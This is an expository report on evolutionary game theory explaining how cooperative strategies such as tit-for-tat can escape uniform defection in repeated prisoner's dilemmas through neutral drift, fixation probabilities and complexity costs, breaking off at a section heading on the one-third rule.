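# Escape from defection by neutral drift in repeated games, and the balance of mutation and selection

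## Repeated games, imitation and chance in a finite population

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members follow set rules of behaviour, or strategies, earn payoffs from one another, and gradually adopt the strategies of those who earn more. One of its oldest subjects is cooperation, meaning behaviour that lowers one individual's payoff and raises another's. When the same two individuals meet repeatedly, each can make cooperation depend on what the other did before, a mechanism called direct reciprocity. It can sustain cooperation once most of a population reciprocates, but how a population gets there from a state in which everyone defects is less obvious. In computer simulations populations do get there, often helped by *neutral drift*, in which the shares of equally successful strategies change by chance alone. A strategy that earns no more than the defectors around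 it can become more common by chance, and cooperation can then become advantageous.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish biological and cultural interpretations of such models. In the biological interpretation, the genome encodes strategies and successful types leave more offspring. In the cultural one, people copy the behaviour of those who do well, which takes far less thought than working out a best reply. The mathematics is much the same, and this report uses the language of imitation for both.

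### The donation game and its repetition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) write the payoffs as R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a defector who meets a cooperator, and S for that cooperator, with T > R > P > S. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get less when both defect than when both cooperate.

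The donation game is the simplest version. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs in one round are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A player who switches from cooperation to defection gains exactly 1, whatever the other player does. Not every prisoner's dilemma has this property, but it keeps the arithmetic below short.

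Repetition changes the game only if the players do not know when it will end. If they know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Models therefore usually include a continuation probability δ, the probability that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 gives ten rounds on average. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, multiply the total payoff by 1 − δ, which puts it on the same scale as the payoff from a single round.

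As δ approaches 1, the weight of any one round approaches zero, and a player's payoff becomes the average per round over infinitely many rounds. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, work in this limit and leave the opening moves unspecified, since these usually don't matter there. They do matter in some cases, such as when two players copy each other and never make a mistake. These players will cooperate for ever if both began by cooperating, and defect for ever if both began by defecting.

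### Five strategies against a defector

A strategy that depends only on the previous round is defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Outcomes are written here with the player's own move first, so CD means "I cooperated, the other defected". *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) describes all the standard strategies this way. Five of them recur throughout the subject.

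ALLD always defects and ALLC always cooperates. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) cooperates if and only if both players made the same move in the last round. Equivalently, it repeats a move that earned 2 or 3 and changes one that earned 0 or −1, which is how it got its name.

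The table gives their average payoffs per round in the endless donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Players make no mistakes, and every strategy except ALLD cooperates in the first round.

| Strategy | Cooperates after CC, CD, DC, DD | Earns against ALLD | ALLD earns against it | Earns against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLC | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| TFT | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
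| GTFT | 1, q, 1, q | −q | 3q | 2 |
| WSLS | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

The four cooperative strategies all earn the full 2 among themselves, but they differ in how they fare against defectors, as the middle of the table shows. TFT loses 1 to a defector in the first round and nothing afterwards, so its average loss over infinitely many rounds is zero. WSLS switches to defection after a defector exploits it and returns to cooperation after mutual defection, so it loses 1 in every second round. GTFT loses 1 in a fraction q of rounds. It can resist defectors only if q is at most 2/3, because a lone defector among GTFT players earns 3q, while they earn 2. Glynatsi and colleagues give the general limit as 1 − c/b.

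TFT became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran from 1978, which had 14 and 63 entries. Those tournaments were error-free, and Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) point out in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that TFT has a weakness when players make mistakes. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and a series of reprisals follows. With rare mistakes in an endless game, all four outcomes become equally common, and each player averages (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1 instead of 2. Two WSLS players recover from the same accident after one round of mutual defection. The table and the worked examples based on it assume that players make no mistakes.

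### Imitation, step by step

The payoffs determine which players do well in a given population. The model also needs rules for how the population changes in response, and the usual choice is pairwise imitation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) describes it in a form that most recent work shares.

There are N players. Each one's payoff is the average of what that player earns against the N − 1 others. A step begins with the random draw of one player, who gets a chance to revise. With probability μ, the *mutation rate*, this player picks a strategy at random from all those available, whether or not anyone currently plays it. Otherwise the player looks at a second randomly drawn player, the role model, and compares payoffs. The player then switches to the model's strategy with probability

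1 / (1 + exp(β × (own payoff − model's payoff))).

The number β is the *selection strength*. At β = 0, the player switches half the time whatever the payoffs. At β = 1, a player copies a model who earns 1 more with probability 0.73, and one who earns 1 less with probability 0.27. At β = 10, these probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.00005. Only the product of β and the payoff difference enters the formula, so strong selection on a small difference can have the same effect as weak selection on a large one. When the two payoffs are equal, the probability is one half at any finite selection strength, which gives rise to neutral drift.

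Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the switching formula from statistical physics, where the counterpart of β is the inverse of a temperature. The higher the temperature, the more "wrong" moves the population makes. They sum payoffs over all co-players instead of averaging them, which matters when comparing selection strengths between papers. In a population of 100, a selection strength of 1 on average payoffs has the same effect as 1/99 on summed payoffs.

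Tkadlec and colleagues let all players revise at once in their simulations, because this runs faster, and one at a time in their calculations, with similar results. In Nowak's model, each player meets only a few random partners before revising, often just one of their own choosing, so chance affects payoffs as well as copying.

The common alternative to pairwise imitation is the Moran process, which came to game theory from population genetics. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Fitness is a baseline plus a multiple of the payoff. Negative payoffs can push fitness below zero, where it has no meaning. To avoid this, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, add c to every payoff. Another remedy is to let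 fitness be exp(β × payoff). A mutant then has exactly the same chance of success under the Moran process as under pairwise imitation, as the next calculation shows.

Unless stated otherwise, the worked examples from here on use the standard case of an endless donation game with b = 3, c = 1, 100 players, pairwise imitation and β = 1.

### The chance that one mutant takes over

Suppose that everyone plays a *resident* strategy B except one player, who has just switched to a *mutant* strategy A. If no further mutation happens, either A or B eventually disappears. The *fixation probability* is the chance that A is the one left, and nearly every quantitative claim about escape from defection depends on it.

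Let j be the number of A players. It goes up by one when a B player draws an A player as model and copies, and down by one when an A player draws a B player and copies. The draws are equally likely in the two cases, since each requires one player of either kind. Only the copying probabilities differ. Write x for β times A's payoff advantage over B, which can depend on j. The step up then has copying probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the step down has 1/(1 + exp(x)), and the backward-to-forward ratio comes out as

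γ(j) = exp(−x) = exp(−β × (A's payoff − B's payoff)).

In the Moran process the same ratio is B's fitness divided by A's, which for exponential fitness is again exp(−x).

Traulsen and Hauert derive the fixation probability from these ratios as follows. Let φ(j) be the probability that A takes over when it has j players. Clearly φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. In between, φ(j) must equal the average of its values after one more step, weighted by the chances of going down, staying put and going up. Steps on which nothing happens drop out of that equation, and what is left relates neighbouring differences:

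φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = γ(j) × (φ(j) − φ(j − 1)).

The first difference is φ(1) − φ(0), which is just φ(1). The second is φ(1) × γ(1), the third φ(1) × γ(1) × γ(2), and so on up to the last. All N differences together must add up to φ(N) − φ(0) = 1. Dividing by the bracket that multiplies φ(1) gives the fixation probability of a single mutant:

φ(1) = 1 / (1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1)).

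The denominator is 1 plus the sum, over i from 1 to N − 1, of the product of the first i ratios. Every product includes γ(1), so a disadvantage when the mutant is alone increases every term in the sum. An advantage that appears only once mutants are numerous reduces only the later terms.

If A and B earn the same at every mixture of the two, A is a *neutral mutant*. Every ratio is then 1, every product is 1, and the denominator is N, so the fixation probability is 1/N, or one in a hundred in the standard case. This also follows from symmetry, because when payoffs make no difference, all N players are equally likely to be the one whose strategy everybody ends up copying. Baek and colleagues call a mutant advantageous if its fixation probability is above 1/N and disadvantageous if it is below.

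Suppose a population starts with one ALLC player and 99 defectors. When there are j ALLC players, each averages (3j − 102)/99 and each defector averages 3j/99, so defectors earn 102/99, or about 1.03, more at every j. This slightly exceeds the cost of 1 because each cooperator receives help from one fewer player than a defector does. Each ratio is exp(1.03), about 2.8, and the products grow geometrically to a sum of order 10⁴⁴. The fixation probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so unconditional cooperation can in principle replace defection by chance, but no simulation will run long enough to show it. In the opposite direction, a single defector among 99 ALLC players takes over with probability 0.64.

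### Why uniform defection is hard to leave

Other mutants do better than ALLC, but a lone mutant can at most tie with ALLD. A player who defects in every round never rewards cooperation, so a mutant that cooperates with defectors in a fraction f of rounds averages −f against each of them and gives each of them 3f. It does best when f is zero, and then it earns 0 like everybody else.

The older, deterministic theory treats the population as infinitely large and follows the share of each strategy with the replicator equation, in which a share changes at a rate equal to the share itself times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population's average. A share of zero stays at zero. ALLC, if present, shrinks away. With δ = 0.9, the first-round loss still counts, and TFT averages −0.1 against ALLD while ALLD averages 0.3 against TFT. The two strategies earn the same when TFT's share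 is 1/18, or 5.6 per cent. Above that share TFT spreads to everyone, and below it TFT dies out. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, call this threshold an invasion barrier. A single TFT mutant in an infinite population is always below it and so dies out.

With infinitely many rounds, the barrier falls to zero and any positive share x of TFT grows. It grows at the rate 2x²(1 − x), because TFT players gain an advantage only when they meet one another. At a share of one in a thousand, x rises by about two millionths per unit of time. If the share is exactly zero, it stays there and the population defects permanently.

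Something outside the replicator equation therefore has to move the population, and mutation can do this without chance. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) added mutation to a deterministic model with ALLC, ALLD and TFT, in which TFT's payoff is slightly reduced to account for its complexity. For some combinations of this reduction and the mutation rate, the population settles into endless oscillations. Steady mutation keeps every strategy's share from staying at zero, and payoff differences drive the oscillations.

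In a finite population, too, imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays, so uniform defection is permanent without mutation. Once mutation has supplied a first copy of another strategy, however, chance can affect whether it spreads, which is impossible in an infinite population. A mutant that ties with ALLD is, while it is alone, as likely to gain a second copy as to vanish. A few lucky draws can make the strategy common enough for its players to profit from meeting one another, so many mutants need not appear at once. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, a finite population with the same three strategies cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, even though ALLD is the only one of the three from which any single player who switches does worse. A lone TFT player among defectors loses only in the one round in which it cooperates, and this loss matters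 less the longer the game lasts.

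## Strategies that earn as much as defectors among defectors

No mutant can earn more than the defectors around it, so an escape from defection has to start with a mutant that earns the same or only slightly less. Game theorists use several definitions of stability, which differ mainly in how they treat mutants that earn the same.

### Ties and stability

E(X, Y) is the average payoff per round of a player with strategy X against a player with strategy Y. Volij (2001) gives the standard definitions in *In defense of DEFECT*. A strategy S is a *Nash equilibrium* if E(S, S) ≥ E(T, S) for every alternative T, so nobody in a population of S players gains by switching. It is a *strict* Nash equilibrium if E(S, S) > E(T, S) for every T other than S, so anyone who switches earns less.

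John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept of an *evolutionarily stable strategy* in 1973. If a mutant T earns as much against such a strategy S as S earns against itself (E(S, S) = E(T, S)), then S must earn more against T than T earns against itself (E(S, T) > E(T, T)). A *neutrally stable strategy* meets the same condition with ≥ in place of >. Every strict Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, every evolutionarily stable strategy is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

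A mutant T is neutral if E(S, S), E(S, T), E(T, S) and E(T, T) are all equal. Everyone then earns the same at every mixture of S and T, in a population of any size. For the replicator equation, Traulsen and Hauert require only that E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) = E(T, T). This is not quite enough in a finite population, because nobody plays against themselves. An S player therefore meets one fewer S player and one more T player than a T player does, so their payoffs differ slightly if one type gives its partners a higher payoff.

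Which of these definitions ALLD meets depends on the other strategies available. If they are ALLC, GTFT and WSLS, ALLD is a strict Nash equilibrium, because each of them cooperates with defectors in some rounds. ALLD remains strict if TFT is added and δ is below 1, because TFT loses payoff by cooperating in the first round. In an endless game, TFT earns as much as ALLD against defectors, and it earns 2 against itself while ALLD earns 0 against TFT, so ALLD is still a Nash equilibrium but is not neutrally stable. If STFT, which defects first and then copies its opponent, is added, ALLD is not a strict Nash equilibrium for any length of game.

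If any strategy is allowed, no strategy is evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued this for all strategies that do not randomise in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, and concluded that it cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about reciprocity.

ALLD remains neutrally stable when δ is below 1. Suppose that a mutant T earns as much as ALLD in a population of defectors. Every round carries some weight, so T can never cooperate with a player who always defects. When two T players meet, both defect in the first round. Each then faces the same history as it would against ALLD, so both keep defecting and earn 0. ALLD also earns 0 against T, so T is exactly neutral. The neutral mutants are therefore the strategies that never cooperate until the other player has done so. A strategy that depends only on the previous round is neutral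 if it opens with defection and defects after mutual defection. Its responses to the other three outcomes can be anything, because those outcomes never occur among defectors.

The argument fails in an endless game, where a few rounds of cooperation don't lower a strategy's average payoff. A strategy can then use its early moves to test whether its opponent is a copy of itself, and cooperate if it is. This is why van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, treat ALLD as neutrally stable in discounted games but open to direct invasion in endless ones.

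Neutral stability is weak protection. García and van Veelen (2016) prove in *In and out of equilibrium I* that, if the continuation probability is large enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a neutral mutant that can give a second mutant an advantage. This applies to cooperative equilibria as much as to ALLD.

### Which strategies tie, and which only come close

The next table ranks strategies by what they earn against ALLD with b = 3 and c = 1. For strategies that tie with ALLD, the last column shows whether the tie holds at every mixture of the two or only while a single player uses the strategy.

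| Strategy | Against ALLD, endless game | Against ALLD, ten rounds on average | Against itself, endless game |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner that opens with defection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 0 | −0.1 | 2 |
| GTFT with q = 1/3 | −0.33 | −0.4 | 2 |
| WSLS | −0.5 | −0.53 | 2 |
| ALLC | −1 | −1 | 2 |

STFT is the simplest neutral mutant. In a population of ALLD and STFT, everyone defects in every round, so an observer could not tell the two apart.

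An extortioner is a strategy that forces its own gain above mutual defection to be a fixed multiple χ, greater than 1, of the other player's gain. If it cooperated with a defector in a fraction f of rounds, it would gain −f and the defector would gain 3f. Since χ is positive, the two gains cannot have opposite signs, so f must be zero. When two extortioners meet, each one's gain must be χ times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, therefore class extortioners as neutral with respect to ALLD. They assume an endless game, in which the opening move does not matter. In a shorter game, an extortioner that opens with cooperation loses payoff against defectors, as TFT does.

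TFT differs from STFT only in its first move, but this lets TFT players earn more than defectors once there are two of them. With j TFT players among 100 in an endless game, each earns 2(j − 1)/99 and the defectors earn nothing, so a lone TFT player earns the same as the defectors and two earn about 0.02 more each. STFT never gets ahead in this way, and it leads out of defection only if some other mutant benefits from its presence.

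GTFT and WSLS lose to defectors throughout the game, so a longer game does not help them. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), which studies TFT, WSLS, an extortioner, ALLC and ALLD on networks, uses the same loss of c/2 for WSLS. In its payoff table, TFT earns only half the reward of mutual cooperation against itself, which is its average payoff when players make rare mistakes. This is still more than defectors earn against TFT, so TFT still gains an advantage from a second copy.

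### How exact must neutrality be?

Exact ties are a mathematical convenience, and small costs or errors would break them. Suppose that a mutant earns s less than the resident at every mixture. Each backward-to-forward ratio is then exp(βs), and the products in the denominator of the fixation probability are successive powers of it. The sum is a geometric series, which gives

fixation probability = (exp(βs) − 1) / (exp(Nβs) − 1).

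Traulsen and colleagues obtain this formula for summed payoffs and point out that it has the same form as the result for a mutant of constant relative fitness. For 100 players and β = 1 it gives:

| Disadvantage s | N × β × s | Fixation probability | Relative to a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.00585 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.00035 | 0.035 |
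| 0.1 | 10 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

A disadvantage of 0.01 barely affects a single comparison, lowering the chance that a defector copies the mutant from 0.5 to 0.4975. But the mutant needs a net gain of 99 players to take over, and the small handicaps multiply. The overall effect depends on the product N × β × s. If it is well below 1, the mutant is effectively neutral. At 1, the mutant's chance of taking over is still more than half the neutral value, and beyond that it falls roughly exponentially. With s = 0.01, the fixation probability drops only from 0.1 to 0.096 among ten players, but from 0.001 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ among 1,000.

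A weaker condition can be enough for escape, because a mutant may not need to take over the whole population. Replacing N by m in the formula gives the chance that the mutant reaches m copies before it dies out. With s = 0.05, a mutant reaches ten copies with probability 0.079, compared with 0.1 for a neutral mutant. Its chance of taking over all 100 players is nearly thirty times lower than a neutral mutant's. If ten copies are enough to make cooperation pay, the relevant product is 10 × β × s, or 0.5.

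The formula also assumes a constant disadvantage, but the disadvantage of cooperative strategies shrinks as they spread. A lone WSLS player among 99 defectors is behind by 0.52, and the gap closes when there are 52 WSLS players. Summing the actual ratios gives a fixation probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3 × 10⁻²³ for a constant disadvantage of the same initial size. One WSLS mutant in 16 million would succeed, so this is still an unlikely way out of defection. GTFT with q = 1/3 overtakes the defectors at 27 players, and about one such mutant in 2,000 succeeds, compared with one in 100 for a neutral mutant.

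### Mistakes

If players sometimes make mistakes, STFT is no longer exactly neutral. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) proves that when there is always some chance of a mistake, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD and a modified version of TFT both have this property. A defector who cooperates by accident will go back to defecting whatever the other player does, so STFT loses c and gains nothing when it rewards the accident.

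Suppose that each intended move goes wrong with probability 0.01. Defectors then cooperate by accident in one round in a hundred, STFT responds by cooperating in the next round, and a lone STFT player earns about 0.01 less than the defectors. For 100 players and β = 1, N × β × s is about 1, so this payoff difference alone would reduce STFT's chance of fixation to a little over half its neutral value.

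But mistakes also help STFT. When one of two STFT players cooperates by accident, the other copies the move, and they can go on exchanging cooperation for many rounds. In an endless game each averages 1, as error-prone TFT players do, far more than defectors earn from one another. STFT earns more than ALLD once the population has at least three copies of it. ALLD is evolutionarily stable here in the formal sense, but even in an infinite population, a share of STFT slightly above 1 per cent would displace it. With an error rate of 0.05, the threshold is 5.6 per cent. The threshold also rises when games are short, because cooperation that starts by accident then has fewer rounds to continue. With ten rounds on average and an error rate of 0.01, it is about 7 per cent.

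Mistakes do give defectors an advantage over a lone conditional player, but the advantage depends on the error rate. When errors are rare, it is small enough that the conditional strategy can still spread by chance in a population of 100.

### The cost of complexity

Conditional strategies also require more of a player than ALLD does. Economists have tried to capture this by representing strategies as *finite automata*, simple machines that play the game, and measuring complexity by the number of states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next after the other player cooperates or defects. ALLD and ALLC need one state, while TFT and STFT need two.

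If complexity carries any penalty, STFT does worse than ALLD in every mixture of the two, and ALLD no longer ties with any more complex strategy. Researchers have disagreed about whether this makes defection permanent, and much of the disagreement comes from the order in which they compare payoffs and complexity.

Binmore and Samuelson, in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, use a modified definition of evolutionary stability in which complexity matters only if residents and mutants earn the same against residents and the same against mutants. In an endless game, TFT earns as much as ALLD against defectors and more than ALLD against TFT, so ALLD is unstable even though TFT needs an extra state. Under this definition, only outcomes that maximise the players' total payoff are stable, which in the prisoner's dilemma means cooperation after an initial phase.

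Volij keeps the standard definition, so complexity matters earlier. TFT and ALLD earn the same payoff among defectors, and ALLD wins the tie because it has fewer states, before TFT's payoff against itself is considered. ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy under this rule. The proof that no other automaton qualifies starts with any equilibrium automaton that has two or more states and constructs a second one that makes the same moves against it, but whose transitions do not depend on what the other player does. The two automata are equally complex and earn the same payoff in every mixture of the two, so the second can spread by drift. Since the second automaton cannot punish anyone, ALLD is a best reply to it and has fewer states than either.

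Volij also describes a population in which players sample fewer than half of the others and choose a best reply to what they find. If the number of states a strategy can have is limited, everyone ends up playing ALLD permanently. But the model's assumptions rule out escape. Players never adopt a strategy that is even slightly worse, and an extra state counts decisively against a strategy however small the disadvantage, as if selection were infinitely strong.

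Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, changed Binmore and Samuelson's model only by giving each state a definite cost, and their result no longer held. Neutrally stable strategies can then support almost any average payoff between mutual defection and full cooperation, if the cost is small enough. Volij attributes the difference in results to the definition of stability rather than the kind of cost. Cooper's definition, like the standard one, counts complexity in every match and then averages over the opponents a player may meet. Binmore and Samuelson's compares average payoffs first and uses complexity only to break ties. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, found that with discounting and a cost proportional to the number of states, the only asymptotically stable set that contains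 a non-random strategy consists of "Defect for Ever" alone. Under the replicator equation, a population near an asymptotically stable set returns to it.

Van Veelen and García add a bound on how large a disturbance ALLD can withstand. For any positive cost per state, a mutant strategy must exceed a minimum share before it can spread, and the minimum does not shrink to zero however one chooses the mutant. With cost k per state, their calculation gives a threshold for TFT of

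((1 − δ)c + k) / (δ(b − c)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a cost of k = 0.01 raises TFT's invasion barrier only from 5.6 to 6.1 per cent. In an endless game the barrier is k/2, or 0.5 per cent for the same k, which is less than one player in a population of 100. A lone TFT player in that population still earns 0.01 less than the defectors because players do not meet themselves, but two TFT players each earn about 0.01 more than the defectors.

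For games with δ below 1, the theory seems to change abruptly when the cost k reaches zero. ALLD has a positive threshold against every mutant at any cost above zero, however small, but loses this protection when the cost is exactly zero. Van Veelen and García reply that in a finite population the probability of each change in composition varies continuously with k, so the population's behaviour at a tiny cost must be close to its behaviour at no cost. For example, everyone in a mixture of STFT and ALLD defects all the time, so STFT's only disadvantage is the cost of its extra state, and the near-neutrality formula applies exactly, with s = k. STFT takes over with probability 0.0095 at k = 0.001, hardly less than without any cost, and with probability 0.000005 at k = 0.1.

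Their simulations agree with this. They add 1 to each payoff of the standard case and use costs per state of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero. In endless games there is almost no cooperation at a cost of 0.1. As the cost falls, average cooperation rises towards its level in the costless game, which is below the full cooperation that Binmore and Samuelson's definition would suggest. It stays lower because some partly cooperative strategies punish any deviation for ever. An opponent that deviates in search of a higher payoff sets off the punishment, and maintaining that threat costs almost nothing when k is small. For a fixed cost, larger populations defect more, as expected if the outcome depends on N × β × s. In the published version, van Veelen and García (2019) conclude that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and the costless level, depending on the cost and the population size.

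A complexity cost for each state makes it harder for a population to leave defection and also easier to return to it. ALLC needs one state fewer than TFT, so among TFT players it earns slightly more than TFT instead of tying with it. ALLC therefore spreads more easily, which leaves the population open to invasion by ALLD.

Another objection would hold even if complexity did not reduce fitness. In *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, André (2023) argues that biological evolution does not produce a new conditional ability unless selection favours it, because complex adaptations are too improbable to arise by chance. His criterion allows a step to a new strategy only if that strategy does strictly better against the resident than the resident does against itself. No strategy does so when the resident is ALLD, so under this criterion STFT cannot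 be reached from ALLD, even though it is neutral.

This objection is more about mutation than about payoffs, and its strength depends on how complex the ability is. STFT requires memory of only one move. In García and van Veelen's simulations, where mutations add, delete or alter a state, a few small changes turn ALLD into STFT, and all of them are neutral among defectors. The objection is more convincing for organisms that would first have to evolve a memory for their partners than for people who copy each other's behaviour and can already remember what someone did last time.

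## How tit-for-tat grows from one copy to a majority

Unlike STFT, TFT can lead a population out of defection without another mutant's help, because in an endless game TFT players earn more than defectors once there are two of them. TFT depends on chance only for its first few copies, and the fixation formula shows how many.

### The endless game

In the standard case, j TFT players are each ahead of the defectors by 2(j − 1)/99, so the backward-to-forward ratio is

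γ(j) = exp(−2(j − 1)/99).

The ratio is 1 for a lone TFT player, 0.98 with two copies, 0.83 with ten and 0.37 with fifty. Multiplying the first i ratios adds up their exponents, which gives exp(−i(i − 1)/99), and the denominator of the fixation probability becomes

1 + 1 + 0.98 + 0.94 + 0.89 + 0.82 + … ≈ 9.84.

TFT takes over with probability 1/9.84, or about 0.10, ten times the chance of a neutral mutant.

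The partial sums also show when chance stops mattering. Traulsen and Hauert derive the probability that i copies take over as the single mutant's probability times the sum of the first i terms. Five TFT players take over with probability 0.49, ten with probability 0.82 and twenty with probability 0.99. Selection helps TFT very little before it reaches ten copies, which it does with probability 0.124, compared with 0.1 for a neutral mutant. Almost all of TFT's tenfold advantage over a neutral mutant arises after that point.

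Mistakes reduce this advantage. In an endless game, even rare mistakes lower the average payoff between two TFT players from 2 to 1, and the fixation probability falls from 0.10 to 0.074. Baek and colleagues report a fixation probability of only 0.013 for 100 players with mistakes. They use a Moran process, and their benefit is 1 instead of 3, so TFT players gain less from meeting one another than in the standard case.

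### Why the chance falls with the square root of population size

The terms in the denominator follow one half of a bell curve, and an integral gives a good approximation to their sum. For large N at a fixed selection strength, the result is

fixation probability ≈ √(2β(b − c) / (πN)),

which is about 1.13/√N in the standard case. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, find the same square-root scaling in the Moran process. It applies to any mutant that ties with the residents while it is alone and does better than they do against further copies of itself.

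The square root follows from a rough argument. Drift brings a mutant to m copies with a probability of about 1/m, and at that point each TFT player has an advantage of about 2m/N. In a large population, m copies with a steady advantage s take over with a probability of about 1 − exp(−βsm), so selection becomes decisive when βsm is around 1. Setting s = 2m/N and β = 1 gives m of about √(N/2), which is 7 copies among 100 players and 22 among 1,000. Drift therefore has to carry TFT to a number of copies that grows as √N, and the chance of this falls as 1/√N.

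A successful takeover by TFT is also faster than one by a neutral mutant. In Antal and Scheuring's model, a neutral mutant that takes over needs N(N − 1) steps on average, while TFT in an endless game needs a number that grows like N^(3/2). They also prove that a lone defector that takes over a TFT population needs the same average time as a lone TFT player that takes over a population of defectors, even if the two takeovers have very different probabilities.

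### Ten rounds instead of infinitely many

If the game lasts m rounds on average, the c that TFT pays in the first round, whoever the partner is, no longer averages out to zero. Both strategies receive b in the first round from any TFT partner, so that benefit makes no difference between them. In the remaining m − 1 rounds, two TFT players each gain b − c per round, and every other pair gains nothing. With a share x of TFT in a large population, TFT's total advantage over ALLD is

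x(m − 1)(b − c) − c,

and this is positive if x is above c/((m − 1)(b − c)). For b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds, the threshold is 1/18, the invasion barrier of 5.6 per cent from the replicator equation.

Among 100 players, TFT's advantage per round is (1.8j − 12)/99, so TFT is behind with up to six copies and ahead with seven or more. The threshold is slightly higher than 5.6 players because players don't play against themselves. From one copy to six, the disadvantages are 0.103, 0.085, 0.067, 0.048, 0.030 and 0.012, which add up to 0.345. The largest term in the denominator of the takeover probability is therefore exp(0.345β). At β = 1, this term is 1.4 and the denominator is 21.4, so TFT takes over with probability 0.047. At β = 10, the term is 32 and the denominator is 186, so the probability is 0.005, about half that of a neutral mutant.

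| Selection strength | Endless game | Ten rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the endless game, TFT never earns less than the defectors, so stronger selection can only help it. Its chance of success approaches one half, because the first change still eliminates the mutant half the time. In the ten-round game, TFT earns less than the defectors in six stages, and it can get through them only if defectors repeatedly copy a player who earns less than they do. Stronger selection makes this less likely. The probability that a defector copies a lone TFT player after comparing payoffs is 0.47 at β = 1 and 0.26 at β = 10.

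Once TFT is past the threshold, stronger selection helps it. Ten copies take over with probability 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 10. According to Traulsen and colleagues, in all games with an invasion threshold, stronger selection makes the fixation probability rise more abruptly from near zero to near one as the starting number passes the threshold. In the ten-round game, a lone TFT mutant has its best chance at a selection strength of about 1. Stronger selection makes TFT too unlikely to reach the threshold, while weaker selection helps it too little once it is past. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) cites a general result that the fixation probability has at most one maximum or minimum at intermediate selection strengths, which is consistent with the single peak here.

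The threshold also changes how TFT's chance depends on population size. In a large population, the disadvantages that TFT has to overcome form a triangle. Its height is 0.1, the lone mutant's disadvantage, and its base is N/18, the number of copies at the threshold, so its area is N/360. The fixation probability falls roughly like exp(−βN/360). Tkadlec and colleagues prove a general version of this for pairwise imitation, with an exponent proportional to the product of selection strength and population size. At β = 1, the exact sums give:

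| Players | Neutral mutant | TFT, endless game | TFT, ten rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In the ten-round game, a single copy of TFT is twice as likely to spread as a neutral mutant among ten players, nearly five times as likely among 100 and about equally likely among 1,000. Nowak and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the Moran process and concluded that intermediate-sized populations are best for starting cooperation. In a very small population, a TFT player who helps a defector gives a noticeable advantage to one of its few competitors. In a very large one, the threshold is too many copies away for drift to reach.

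### The one-third rule

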